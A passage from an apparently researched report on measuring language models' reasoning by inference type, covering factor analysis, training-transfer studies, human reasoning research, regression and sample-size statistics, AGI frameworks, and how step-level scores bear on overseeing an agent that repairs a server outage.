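| Cedar | 84 | 58 | 71 |
| Elm | 90 | 57 | 73.5 |
| Fir | 96 | 66 | 81 |

The correlation between the two types is 0.95, yet every model is about 30 points worse at abduction. Both facts can hold because a correlation depends only on how far each score lies from the average for its own test. Taking 30 points off every abductive score also lowers the average by 30, so the correlation doesn't change. Factor analysis works from correlations, so it can't detect such a gap either, and all the studies above would have found the same factors if every model had scored 30 points lower on half the tasks.

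One score is enough to rank these models. Their deduction scores put them in nearly the same order as their abduction scores. Only Cedar and Elm swap places, and they are one point apart on abduction.

An average score isn't enough to set a safety threshold. Suppose the online shop will let a model restart servers without approval if the model is right at least 80% of the time. Fir's average of 81% meets that threshold, and its deductive score is well above it. But deciding which server to restart requires working out what went wrong, and the shop would find out in production that Fir gets about one in three questions of that kind wrong.

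Instead of testing everything, an evaluator who has measured both types on earlier models could test a new model only on deduction and subtract 30 points from that score to estimate its abductive score. For these five models, the estimate would be off by at most four points. It would fail once a developer trained a model specifically on diagnosis or specifically on proofs, so evaluators would have to keep checking the gap on new models.

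A gap also doesn't prove that abduction is a separate ability, because the abductive questions may have been harder. Matched comparisons try to solve this problem. It matters less for the shop's decision, as long as the questions resemble real outages, because a model that fails a third of them will cause trouble whether it is weak at abduction or outages are difficult.

### Training on one type and testing on another

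Correlations across existing models can't show how improving one kind of inference would affect the others. Two groups of researchers have tested this directly. If training a model on deduction also makes it better at abduction, the two presumably have something in common.

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, on worked solutions to puzzles with no real-world content. The deductive task was to assign "true" or "false" to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula was true. The inductive task was to continue a sequence of numbers, and the abductive task was to work backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true. Two larger models wrote the solutions, and the researchers tried four training methods, giving 16 combinations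 of small model, larger model and method for each type of inference.

Training on deduction improved induction and abduction in nine of the 16 cases each. Training on abduction improved deduction in four and induction in five. The researchers call deduction a "universal donor", which overstates a benefit that appeared in slightly more than half the cases. In the most successful set-up, Qwen3-8B began at about 80% on the deductive puzzles. Training on deduction raised that to 92% and training on induction to 89%, but training on abduction lowered it to 75%.

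They also tested the models on five sets of questions in ordinary language, including True Detective and the claims in RECV. These are the best averages that each kind of training achieved, using solutions from the Llama teacher:

| Student | Deduction | Induction | Abduction | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.1 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.1 |

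The order is the same for both students, but the differences are small, especially for Qwen3-8B. More surprisingly, on the abductive questions in True Detective, both students did best after training on deduction and worst after training on abduction.

The teaching material may explain the slow progress on abduction better than Cao and colleagues' suggestion that abduction is inherently hard to learn. The Llama teacher solved only 16% of the abductive puzzles, compared with 33% of the deductive ones and 55% of the inductive ones, and the researchers did not remove its wrong solutions. The Qwen teacher solved 74% of the abductive puzzles, but the researchers had to discard almost half of its abductive solutions because they were empty or gibberish.

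Solutions from the Llama teacher made Qwen3-8B worse at the puzzles in 43 of 48 comparisons, yet the model's best average on the ordinary-language questions came from that same teacher. The benefit on those questions may therefore come from something other than the type of inference, such as a habit of setting out steps in order.

The researchers also acknowledge that they used only one kind of puzzle for each type of inference. The deductive and abductive puzzles both involve searching for truth values that make something true, so transfer between them may depend on that resemblance. Separating the effect of the inference from the effect of the puzzle would require several kinds of puzzle for each type.

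Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) created the original versions of these puzzles in *Beyond 'Aha!'*. They call deduction, induction and abduction "meta-abilities" and trained a separate specialist model in each, using rewards for correct answers instead of worked solutions. They did not measure how each specialist did on the other two types of inference. They tested the specialists on mathematics, programming and science, where the type of training made little difference. For the smaller of two Qwen models, the average mathematics score rose from 38.8% to 39.9% with deduction, 39.8% with induction and 39.4% with abduction. For the larger one, it rose from 46.9% to 51.2%, 49.6% and 49.3%, respectively.

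Hu and colleagues argue that the specialists nevertheless have complementary strengths. The smaller model's mathematics score rises to 49.9% if a problem counts as solved when any of the three specialists solves it. But three attempts nearly always beat one, even without separate abilities. A model that solves a problem a third of the time has a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three independent tries. A fair comparison would use three specialists in the same type of inference, trained from different random starting points, and the published results don't include one.

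When the three specialists were merged, the smaller model scored 41.0% and the larger 51.3%. The larger model's score was practically the same as that of its deduction specialist alone, which is unsurprising because the merger gave deduction a weight of 1, induction 0.2 and abduction 0.1.

Both studies therefore provide stronger evidence that training on abstract puzzles helps small models in general than they do that deduction, induction and abduction are distinct skills. If the three were exactly the same skill, the uneven transfer that Cao and colleagues found would be hard to explain, but differences in the training material could have produced much of it.

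### Human reasoning tests

Research on this question in people began about a century before research on it in AI. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores for a 1993 book and arranged mental abilities in three layers, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. The narrow reasoning abilities included one for step-by-step reasoning, which is mostly deductive, one for induction and one for reasoning with quantities, but none for abduction. Psychologists in this tradition usually count analogy problems as tests of induction.

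In 2005, another psychologist, Oliver Wilhelm, pointed out a flaw in the evidence for that division. Tests of deduction usually use sentences, tests of induction usually use shapes, and tests of quantitative reasoning use numbers, so Carroll's three factors might really be verbal, figural and numerical reasoning. Wilhelm found that statistical models that divided people's scores by content fitted better than models that divided them into deduction and induction, and that the kind of inference added little once the models accounted for content.

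AI evaluations can easily create the same confusion, because proofs usually come in symbols, diagnoses in prose and grid puzzles in pictures, and models differ greatly in how well they handle each. In the Raven experiment, the picture version had almost nothing in common with the general benchmarks, but presenting the puzzles in symbols instead nearly doubled GPT-5's score. An evaluator who had labelled the picture puzzles "induction" and the general benchmarks "deduction" would have reported a difference between types of inference, when the difference was largely in how well models read pictures.

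### One process or two?

Experimental psychologists have looked for the difference in another way, by asking people to judge the same arguments by two standards. Take two arguments about a server:

- If a server loses power, it speeds up. Server 7 lost power. So server 7 sped up.
- Server 7 lost power. So server 7 went silent.

The upper argument is valid but absurd. The lower one isn't valid, because it has no premise about what happens to a server without power, but its conclusion is very probable. In 2001, Lance Rips gave people arguments of both kinds. Those who judged whether the conclusion had to follow tended to prefer the valid but absurd arguments, while those who judged how strongly the premises supported the conclusion tended to prefer the invalid but probable ones. If people placed every argument on one scale from weak to strong, both groups should have ranked the arguments in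 the same order. Rips concluded that deduction and induction are two kinds of reasoning.

In 2011, Henrik Singmann and Karl Christoph Klauer reanalysed four earlier experiments and found that a single process could explain the results. They then ran two new experiments that varied validity and plausibility independently, and again found that the two sets of instructions shifted people's judgements in different directions. They took this as evidence for at least two processes.

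In 2018, Rachel Stephens, John Dunn and Brett Hayes showed that this doesn't follow. They tested a large family of mathematical models, some with one scale of argument strength and some with two, against three bodies of data, including Singmann and Klauer's. The only testable model they could not reject had a single scale, with separate thresholds for calling an argument valid and for calling it strong. The thresholds can move independently from one set of arguments to another. For instance, a believable conclusion might lower the threshold for "strong" a lot and the threshold for "valid" hardly at all, which would reverse the order of the two server arguments without a second process.

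They and a colleague tried a harder test in 2020. If deduction relies on a separate, reflective process, lessons in logic should strengthen that process in particular. The lessons made people better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, and in one of the two experiments they affected deductive and inductive judgements differently. The single-scale model could still account for the results.

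Stratified evaluation can still be useful despite these findings. Someone who uses the same sense of argument strength for deduction and induction can be good at induction but bad at deduction, because they call arguments valid too readily. Their scores on the two types would differ, and an employer who needed valid arguments would want to know. To improve at deduction, the person would need to be stricter about what they call valid, but wouldn't have to learn a new way of thinking.

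Some of the failures described earlier look like cases where a model set the wrong threshold for accepting an answer. In the syllogism experiment, GPT-4 often picked a statement that followed from the premises when the question asked for an explanation. On the abductive claims in RECV, models tended to reject conclusions that the annotators thought the evidence supported well enough. Clearer instructions might fix either problem with less work than training would. Researchers could test this by giving models the server arguments with both sets of instructions, which would take only a list of arguments and two prompts.

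But the psychologists use "induction" broadly, to mean judging the strength of any kind of argument, so their experiments can't separate induction as a type of inference from abduction or analogy. The experiments also don't test thinking of a hypothesis, the half of abduction that gives models the most trouble, because participants only judge arguments they are given.

### From people to models

Ilić and Gignac's failure to fit a human theory to models' scores is one good reason to be careful about applying any of this to AI. Another comes from Haznitrama and colleagues, who compared which versions of their memory and card-sorting tests were hard for people and for models. Two people typically found the same versions hard, with a median correlation of 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as closely. The other eight models' results either didn't correlate with people's or tended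 to be relatively better on the versions where people struggled.

Samples of models also differ from the samples of people in psychological studies, because a public leaderboard contains many slightly altered versions of the same few models. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 for this reason. Kearns kept nearly all of a similar collection, so a few popular families of models could have a large influence on the factors.

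The greatest difference between models and people is that developers can change a model's abilities one at a time. The general factor in human intelligence has survived a century of testing, partly because nobody can quickly retrain a whole population on one skill, such as writing proofs. In the study of logic skills described earlier, training made a small Llama model far better at translating sentences into symbols but worse at judging validity. A strong general factor across today's models arises mainly because developers have tended to improve all abilities together, with larger models and more varied data. If some developers begin to specialise, for example by training heavily on proofs because a computer can mark them, deductive scores could rise faster than abductive ones, and correlations from older models would not predict the change.

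## Other ways to divide a test, and what dividing costs

Many benchmarks already come with separate scores for some groups of questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recorded such scores in 363 cases and found none in 91. The groups can be difficulty levels, subjects or anything else the researchers find convenient. An evaluator who wants to report scores by inference type therefore has to show that this division is more informative than the alternatives and that the test has enough questions to support it.

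### Rivals to inference type

Difficulty is the obvious alternative to inference type, because a group's average score depends on how hard its questions are. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) warns that scores on part of a benchmark often reflect this. But evaluators have to decide whose measure of difficulty to use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology analysed 22 models' answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) reports that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

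Human pass rates may not be a better guide. Liu and colleagues report that, on LogiEval, models scored 86% where people scored 18%, and 0% where people scored 31%. However, the 86% and the 0% each rest on seven answers, apparently one from each model to a single question.

Tests can be divided by subject, and Humanity's Last Exam sorts its questions into eight. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examined 29 models' answers to the exam's text-only multiple-choice questions. Subject explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. Simulations showed that the analysis would have detected clearly distinct abilities but could have missed small differences.

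Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*. The four factors that best explained differences between 72 models cut across subjects. They seemed to correspond to multi-step calculation, recall, explaining concepts and judging particular cases. These are closer to kinds of thinking than to school subjects, but they aren't the four inference types. The researchers also based the factors' names on suggestions from GPT-5.

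Even a detail of question format, such as which answer is correct, can affect models' results. Jiang and colleagues also analysed 1,000 questions from bAbI's "basic deduction" task, the one about Gertrude the sheep. The questions fell into three clusters that largely matched the animal that was the correct answer, though they should have behaved alike if the task measured a single ability. Some models may tend to answer "wolf" whatever the premises are, because wolves are frightening. If so, a gap between two models' deduction scores on this task could partly reflect which animal each tends to name. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a navigation task, where questions with the answer "yes" behave differently from those with the answer "no".

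It could also be useful to divide tests by context length. One of the eight factors in Maimon and colleagues' study was reading long documents. A three-line puzzle and a 50,000-word server log can both require abduction, but a model might fail on the log only because it lost track of something near the start.

Evaluators could also group questions by whether anyone can check the answer. The checkable questions would only partly overlap with the deductive ones. A computer can check a formal proof, but it can also test an inductive rule on new cases, and a long deduction in ordinary prose may be hard for anyone to check. This grouping is useful because users can catch a wrong answer before acting on it only if they can check it.

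How easily answers can be checked also affects which questions end up in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives guidance on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It warns that automating marking can push evaluators towards abilities that machines can easily score. A test built this way might contain plenty of deduction and very little open-ended abduction.

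### Deduction or textual entailment?

LogiEval, the benchmark of exam questions, shows how easily a division by type of inference can be confused with a division by question format. In its most common format, textual entailment, the solver reads a passage and judges whether a statement follows from it. Of LogiEval's 6,235 questions, 3,402 are in this format and 3,681 are deductive, so between 848 and 3,402 are both. Liu and colleagues don't publish a table of type against format, so the exact number is unknown.

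These are the percentages of questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered correctly, grouped both ways. The "all other" rows are weighted averages of the published scores.

| Group | LogiEval | LogiEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 75.2 | 28.0 |
| All other formats | 83.7 | 53.4 |
| Deductive | 77.6 | 35.7 |
| All other types | 85.0 | 40.2 |

On the full benchmark, Gemini scores 7.4 points lower on deduction than on the other types of inference, and 8.5 points lower on textual entailment than on the other formats. If every textual-entailment question is deductive, the format alone would produce a gap of nearly 8 points between deduction and the other types, and Gemini might have no trouble with deduction itself.

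If only 848 questions are both deductive and textual entailment, then all the non-deductive questions are textual entailment, and the format would instead make deduction look 6.5 points easier than the rest. Gemini's real weakness in deduction would then be much larger than 7.4 points. Neither extreme is realistic, but readers can't tell from the published scores which is closer to the truth.

Gemini's scores on LogiEval-Hard differ by 25 points across formats but by less than 5 across types of inference. It scored 28% on textual entailment, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Some answer keys may be wrong, or Gemini may misread the same passages as the small model whose failures were used to select the questions.

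### A regression on every answer

Evaluators can separate inference type from its rivals with a regression, which estimates the effect of each attribute while holding the others constant. The data consist of one row for every model's answer to every question. Because an answer is either right or wrong, the regression predicts the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, where P is the probability of one:

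log [P / (1 − P)] = model + difficulty + format + content + type + (model × type)

Each term on the right is estimated from the data. The "type" term, called a main effect, is how much easier or harder an inference type is for all models alike. The "model × type" term, called an interaction, is how much better or worse a particular model does on a type than its general ability and the type's general difficulty would predict.

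Suppose the imaginary models Alder and Birch take a new test:

| Model | Deductive | Abductive |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90% (odds of 9 to 1) | 69% (odds of 9 to 4) |
| Birch | 80% (odds of 4 to 1) | 50% (odds of 1 to 1) |

For each model, the odds of a correct answer on abduction are a quarter of those on deduction, which is a main effect with no interaction. It would be useful to know that abduction is harder, but Alder is the better choice for either kind of work. If Birch had scored 85% on abduction instead, it would trail Alder on deduction but lead on abduction. That would be an interaction, and the right choice of model would depend on the job.

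The example also shows that an interaction can depend on the scale. Alder loses 21 percentage points on abduction and Birch loses 30, so a regression on plain percentages would show an interaction, although the regression on odds shows none. Evaluators can be most confident that profiles differ when the models' ranking reverses between types of inference, because no choice of scale can remove a reversal.

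NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models it tested. This is a main effect of subject, and it doesn't show that any one model has a special weakness in chemistry. Similarly, if language models did worse at abduction than at deduction, that would not show that their profiles differ from one another.

The difficulty ratings have to come from a source other than the answers being analysed. If evaluators rated each question by how many of the tested models got it wrong, the ratings would absorb any main effect of inference type. Evaluators could instead use earlier models' results and add a term for whatever makes each question unusually hard, which would make the regression a mixed model. NIST recommends mixed models as a promising approach, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets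 out a simple version for comparing several models on the same questions.

The regression should also include a "model × format" term, because a model's trouble with one format can look like trouble with a type of inference. On LogiEval, Grok 3 correctly answered about 128 fewer deduction questions than QwQ-32B (3.5 points) and about 67 fewer syllogisms (22 points). If all the syllogisms are deductive, they account for about half of Grok 3's deficit on deduction. If a "model × type" effect disappears once the regression includes format, format is the better way to divide the scores.

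A regression can't separate the effects of attributes that always occur together. If all of LogiEval's textual-entailment questions are deductive, only 279 deductive questions are in other formats. Evaluators who want to run this test need to write questions that combine inference types and formats that don't usually occur together, such as abductive questions with three options and deductive questions with written answers.

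It also helps to ask each question several times. NIST compared two tasks on which models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other consists of judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent between attempts at the same problem, but their performance varied more between problems. A user could learn to avoid the table problems that a model reliably gets wrong, but it is harder to plan around a model that gives different answers about the same argument.

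### How many questions a score needs

Splitting a test leaves fewer questions in each group, which makes each score less precise. For a score p on n independent questions, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The seven models tested on LogiEval averaged 87% on its 379 analogical questions. A score at that level has a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way, compared with about 1.4 points for the 3,681 deductive questions. Qwen3-235B has the highest analogical score, 90.5%, but its 0.9-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 could easily be chance.

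These intervals matter for predicting performance on similar questions, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. Someone comparing models on only these 379 questions doesn't need to account for which questions were chosen, though the models' answers may still vary between runs.

Comparing two models takes more questions than most small groups contain. Suppose one model's true accuracy is 80% and another's is 85%. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there isn't one. If each model answers its own random sample, each needs

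n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05²

or about 900 questions. For four inference types, that comes to 3,600 per model.

Fewer questions are needed if both models answer the same ones, because neither can get an easier set by chance. The number needed then depends on how often only one of them is right. If the stronger model alone is right on 10% of the questions and the weaker one alone on 5%, about 460 questions of each type are enough to detect the five-point gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis whenever practical. Under some simplifying assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes about 969 shared questions.

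Detecting a difference in profiles is harder still, because the evaluator has to compare one model's lead on deduction with its lead on abduction, and both leads are uncertain. With the same rate of disagreement between the models, finding a five-point difference between the two leads takes about 930 questions of each type, twice as many as finding a five-point lead on one type. So a test can be large enough to rank models on every type but too small to show that their profiles differ.

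Repeating questions can make up for some of the shortage. In an example from Miller, the smallest gap that a 198-question test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when each question is answered ten times instead of once. Further repeats help less and less, because the choice of questions becomes the main source of uncertainty.

Questions that share a passage add less information than the same number of unrelated questions, since a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, the usual measure of a score's imprecision.

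Labelling questions probably costs far less than writing hundreds of good analogical or abductive ones with answers that experts accept. Liu and colleagues paid annotators a base rate of $15 an hour. At that rate, if two people each labelled the same 3,600 questions and spent a minute on each, the work would take 120 hours in total and cost $1,800.

### Eighty-four comparisons

More scores also mean more chances to find a difference that isn't real. Seven models form 21 pairs, and comparing every pair on four inference types takes 84 tests. If the models were all equally good and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about four tests would show a difference. Reporting only those four would make the models seem to have distinct profiles.

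*evalci* (2026) describes free software that corrects for this across all the comparisons, including any a user might prefer to leave out. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, ranks the results from least to most likely to be chance. With 84 tests, the first result must have a probability below 0.05/84, or about 0.0006, of arising by chance. The next must be below 0.05/83, and so on until one fails. This keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5%.

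The other method, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. It detects more real differences than Holm's procedure but allows a few false ones, so it suits a developer looking for weaknesses to investigate. Holm's procedure is better for a public claim that one model is worse than another at abduction.

Stricter thresholds require more questions. Meeting Holm's strictest threshold here would take over 1,000 shared questions per type, instead of the 460 needed for a single comparison. Evaluators can avoid much of this increase by deciding in advance which few comparisons matter.

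### Small groups and partial pooling

An evaluator with only 40 abductive questions could report a very uncertain score or drop the group. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each group's score towards the overall average, and moves small groups further than large ones. The adjusted score is

w × group score + (1 − w) × overall score

where w = τ² / (τ² + s²). Here τ is how far the true scores for different types usually lie from the overall score, and s is the standard error of the group's score.

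Suppose a model scores 80% overall and 90% on abduction, and true scores on each type of inference usually lie about 4 points from the overall score. With 40 abductive questions, s is about 6.3 points and w is 0.29, so the adjusted score is 83%. With 400 questions, s is 2 points and w is 0.8, so the adjusted score is 88%, closer to the observed 90% because more questions support it.

Mixed models like those NIST describes do this automatically for any groups they treat as a sample from a larger population. But four inference types are too few to estimate τ well from one AI model's scores, so evaluators should estimate it from the scores of many AI models.

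Partial pooling can also hide a serious weakness. If the model had scored 60% on the 40 abductive questions, its adjusted score would be 74%. That may be the best single estimate, but an engineer deciding whether to let the model restart servers should also see the 60%, and should probably test the model on more abductive questions before trusting either figure.

### Two frameworks for general intelligence

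Two recent frameworks divide AI abilities much more broadly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It proposes that evaluators score AI systems on ten faculties, including reasoning, perception, memory and social cognition. Each system would take the same tests as a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and its profile would show what share of them it outperformed on each faculty.

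The appendix divides reasoning into deductive, inductive, abductive, analogical and mathematical. Its definitions of the first four are close to those used here. But the proposed profile has only one score for reasoning, so strength at deduction could make up for weakness at abduction. The framework also lists "fluid reasoning", which mixes deduction, induction and abduction, under a different faculty called problem solving. An evaluator could use the appendix's categories as labels, but would have to decide where to put questions that require more than one type of inference.

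DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where it thought better tests were most needed: learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), attention, executive functions and social cognition (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). Reasoning is not among them, presumably because DeepMind thinks existing tests cover it better, but the tests of abduction and analogy have the problems described earlier.

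*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also uses ten abilities, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence that builds on Carroll's work. Each ability contributes up to 10% of a total score. Within reasoning, deduction is worth 2% and induction 4%, and planning, adapting to feedback and understanding other people's minds make up the rest. LogiEval, by contrast, has three times as many deductive questions as inductive ones.

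The framework from Hendrycks and colleagues has no separate entries for abduction or analogy, so a system that was bad at finding explanations could in principle still score 100%, unless another task happened to expose the weakness. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%, but Hendrycks and colleagues also publish the component scores. Of the 10 percentage points available for reasoning, GPT-4 got none and GPT-5 got 7. Neither got any for storing long-term memories. Both models are now out of date, but the breakdown shows that a framework can include both a total and the scores that make it up.

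### Several labels and one headline score

Evaluators don't have to choose a single division. They can label each question by several attributes and publish every model's result on it. A few rows might look like this:

| Question | Type | Format | Subject | Words | Checked by | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is Gertrude afraid of? | Deductive | Written | Animals | 20 | Exact match | Right | Right |
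| What colour is Greg? | Inductive | Written | Animals | 15 | Exact match | Right | Wrong |
| Why did the database go silent? | Abductive | Written | Computing | 900 | Expert | Wrong | Right |

A program can fill in each question's format and length, and a question's source often shows its subject. Only the inference type needs much human judgement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to identify the components of what they measure and to measure each one separately. With records like these, a reader who disagrees with the evaluator's components can regroup the questions without running the models again.

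Reporting a separate score for every combination of labels would leave too few questions in each group. Four types, three formats, five subjects and three levels of difficulty make 180 groups, so LogiEval would have an average of about 35 questions per group. The regression avoids this by estimating the effect of each attribute from all the questions.

Jiang and colleagues have built OpenEval, a public repository of such records with more than 8 million results on 225,000 questions from 64 datasets. Researchers can also use these records to find bad questions. On a few MMLU questions, the models that did best on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models, which can happen when the answer key is wrong.

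The main objection to publishing individual questions is that developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores will then overstate what models can do. Alon Jacovi and colleagues argued in 2023 that benchmark authors should stop posting test data as plain text. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy gives an advantage to whoever holds the data, and that open records help researchers detect contamination. But detecting contamination doesn't fix the test, and the DeepMind framework calls for private questions for this reason.

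An evaluator can keep the questions private and still publish most of the table, including the labels and right-or-wrong marks that the regression requires. Outsiders would be unable to check the labels, however. For example, they couldn't have noticed that bAbI's deduction questions cluster by animal without the answer key. Independent reviewers could check the private questions instead, and the evaluator could release a sample and replace it with new questions.

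Evaluators can keep a headline score if they publish its weights and margin of error. For LogiEval, they would state next to the total that deduction makes up 59% of it, and that the 379 analogical questions are too few to reliably separate models less than five points apart.

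## Overseeing agents that combine kinds of inference

An AI agent works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, and acts on its conclusions. The steps often call for different kinds of inference, and a mistake in an early one can ruin the rest. A supervisor who knows how the agent scores on each kind of inference might be able to predict where it will make mistakes, provided that scores on separate test questions carry over to steps inside a task.

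### From the logs to a repair

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to fix its outage. The previous version of the software has a security hole, so the agent isn't allowed to reinstall it and has to find out what went wrong.

Reinstalling the old version fixed eleven of the twelve earlier outages that followed an update, so the agent concludes that such outages usually come from the update. To explain tonight's outage, it infers that the update emptied the list of addresses from which the database accepts connections. The database accepts every connection from an address on its list, so the agent works out that adding the checkout servers to the list would make the database accept their connections. It then edits the list.

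| Step | Inference type | Proper check |
|---|---|---|
| Outages that begin just after an update usually come from the update. | Inductive | Look for exceptions, and ask whether the earlier outages resemble this one. |
| The update emptied the list of addresses. | Abductive | Compare this with other possible causes, and open the list. |
| Putting the checkout servers on the list would let them connect. | Deductive | Check the logic with a program, and the premises against the database's manual. |
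| The agent edits the list. | None | Confirm that the agent has permission and can undo the edit, then watch whether orders resume. |

A check that suits one step can be useless for another. A program could confirm in a fraction of a second that the deduction is valid, but that wouldn't rule out a faulty security certificate as the cause of the outage, in which case the shop would still be down. The generalisation needs a different check, because reinstalling software often restarts the database too, and the restarts may have fixed some of those eleven outages. The edit is an action, not an inference, and an agent can reason perfectly but still lack permission to make it.

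### What the step scores imply

Suppose the agent's inductive step is right 80% of the time, its abductive step 60% and its deductive step 95%. These figures are invented. If errors at the three steps are independent, and the repair works only when all three are right, the chance of success is

0.80 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.456

or 45.6%. The average of the three scores is 78%, so a pooled score would make the agent look much more dependable than it is.

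| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 45.6% |
| Abductive step raised to 0.90 | 68.4% |
| Inductive step made perfect | 57.0% |
| Deductive step made perfect | 48.0% |

Raising one step's score by a point raises the chance of success by the product of the other two scores, which is 0.76 points for abduction, 0.57 for induction and 0.48 for deduction. A point gained at abduction, the weakest step, therefore adds the most. A developer who improved only this agent's deduction could add at most 2.4 points to its success rate.

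For hard faults, 0.60 may be generous, since no model in AbductionBench solved more than 10% of the cloud-system cases.

### Linked errors and second chances

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing outage makes several steps harder at once. The error rates are 20%, 40% and 5%. If no two errors occurred in the same outage, the agent would get all three steps right 35% of the time. If the agent also got the diagnosis wrong in every outage where it got the induction or the deduction wrong, it would get all three right 60% of the time.

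Suppose half of the shop's outages are familiar and half are obscure:

| Outages | Induction | Abduction | Deduction | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 81% |
| Obscure | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 19% |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 50% |

The average scores are the same as before and the success rate is slightly higher, but most of the failures now come from obscure outages. An engineer who had watched the agent fix several familiar outages in a row would trust it too much.

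An agent can also notice a mistake and recover. Suppose it opens the address list before editing it, which exposes half of its wrong diagnoses, and its next guess is right 60% of the time. The abductive step then succeeds 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 72% of the time, and the whole task's success rate is 54.7%. These rates are probably optimistic, since outages the agent misdiagnoses at first are more likely to be obscure.

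How often models recover from mistakes seems to depend on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 small models on six benchmarks and counted how often a trace with at least one detected failure still ended in the right answer. On competition mathematics, reasoning models recovered in 40.8% of these traces and ordinary models in 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a newer version of the logic benchmark described earlier, reasoning models recovered less often than ordinary ones (11.1% versus 24.5%). Some of these recoveries were lucky guesses. An agent also has less opportunity to recover than a model answering test questions, because it may damage the database before it notices its mistake.

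Some repairs work even when the diagnosis is wrong. Restoring all of the database's settings from last night's backup would fix the address list and any other setting the update had changed. An agent that chose such repairs could succeed more often than you would expect from its abductive score.

### Splitting published arguments into typed steps

To use a profile on a real agent, someone has to split its work into steps and label each one. *ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark published at the 2026 AAAI conference, tests whether models can do this with scientific arguments. It uses 70 articles from *Nature Communications*, half in biology and half in the physical sciences. Ten models received each article's introduction, along with short statements extracted from it and from the abstracts of the works it cites.

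The models had to rebuild the argument as a tree leading from premises to the article's central idea. Each step needed a pair of premises that fit its type of inference: a rule and a case for deduction, a common pattern and a case for induction, or existing knowledge and an unexplained observation for abduction. The models could add premises that the article left unstated. A panel of three models then voted on whether each conclusion followed, given the type of inference the step was labeled with. The panel's verdicts matched human verdicts just over 88% of the time.

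On average, only 28.3% of the steps were correct. That figure counts a step as wrong if its premises don't form a proper pair, whereas the scores by type leave such steps out. These are the percentages for four of the models and the average for all ten:

| Model | All steps | Abductive | Inductive | Deductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 41.4 | 72.5 | 55.5 | 56.9 |
| o3 | 35.6 | 57.4 | 42.2 | 40.0 |
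| Grok 3 | 33.1 | 87.1 | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.8 | 56.9 | 59.3 | 63.4 |
| Average of ten models | 28.3 | 61.6 | 55.9 | 51.0 |

Much of GPT-4o's low overall score comes from improperly formed steps. Its properly formed steps were right about 60% of the time, so only about a quarter of its steps can have been properly formed.

Deduction has the lowest average, the reverse of the invented agent's profile. This may be because a step labelled "deductive" must meet the strictest standard. If a model gives that label to a merely plausible step, the panel should reject it because the conclusion could be false, but it might accept the same step labelled "abductive". The deductive score would then partly measure how often a model presents a guess as a proof. A supervisor would want to know that, since an engineer is less likely to question a diagnosis that looks proven.

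These results are weak evidence about how well the models themselves reason, because the models were reconstructing other people's arguments. The models on the panel were also among those tested, and all ten date from 2025 or earlier. But a program that automatically labelled an agent's steps would face much the same task, and in 2025 the best model got fewer than half of the steps right.

### Typing a claim before testing it

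An agent could instead label its claims as it works. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes that the agent write a record of each claim before acting on it. The record contains the claim, the kind of reasoning it requires, the evidence, the tests and their results, anything missing, and a verdict. The system may not make a lasting change, such as carrying out a plan or storing a memory, without this record.

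Chang and Chang distinguish ten kinds of reasoning and give each its own standard. Four of them correspond to the inference types:

| Kind | Standard | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
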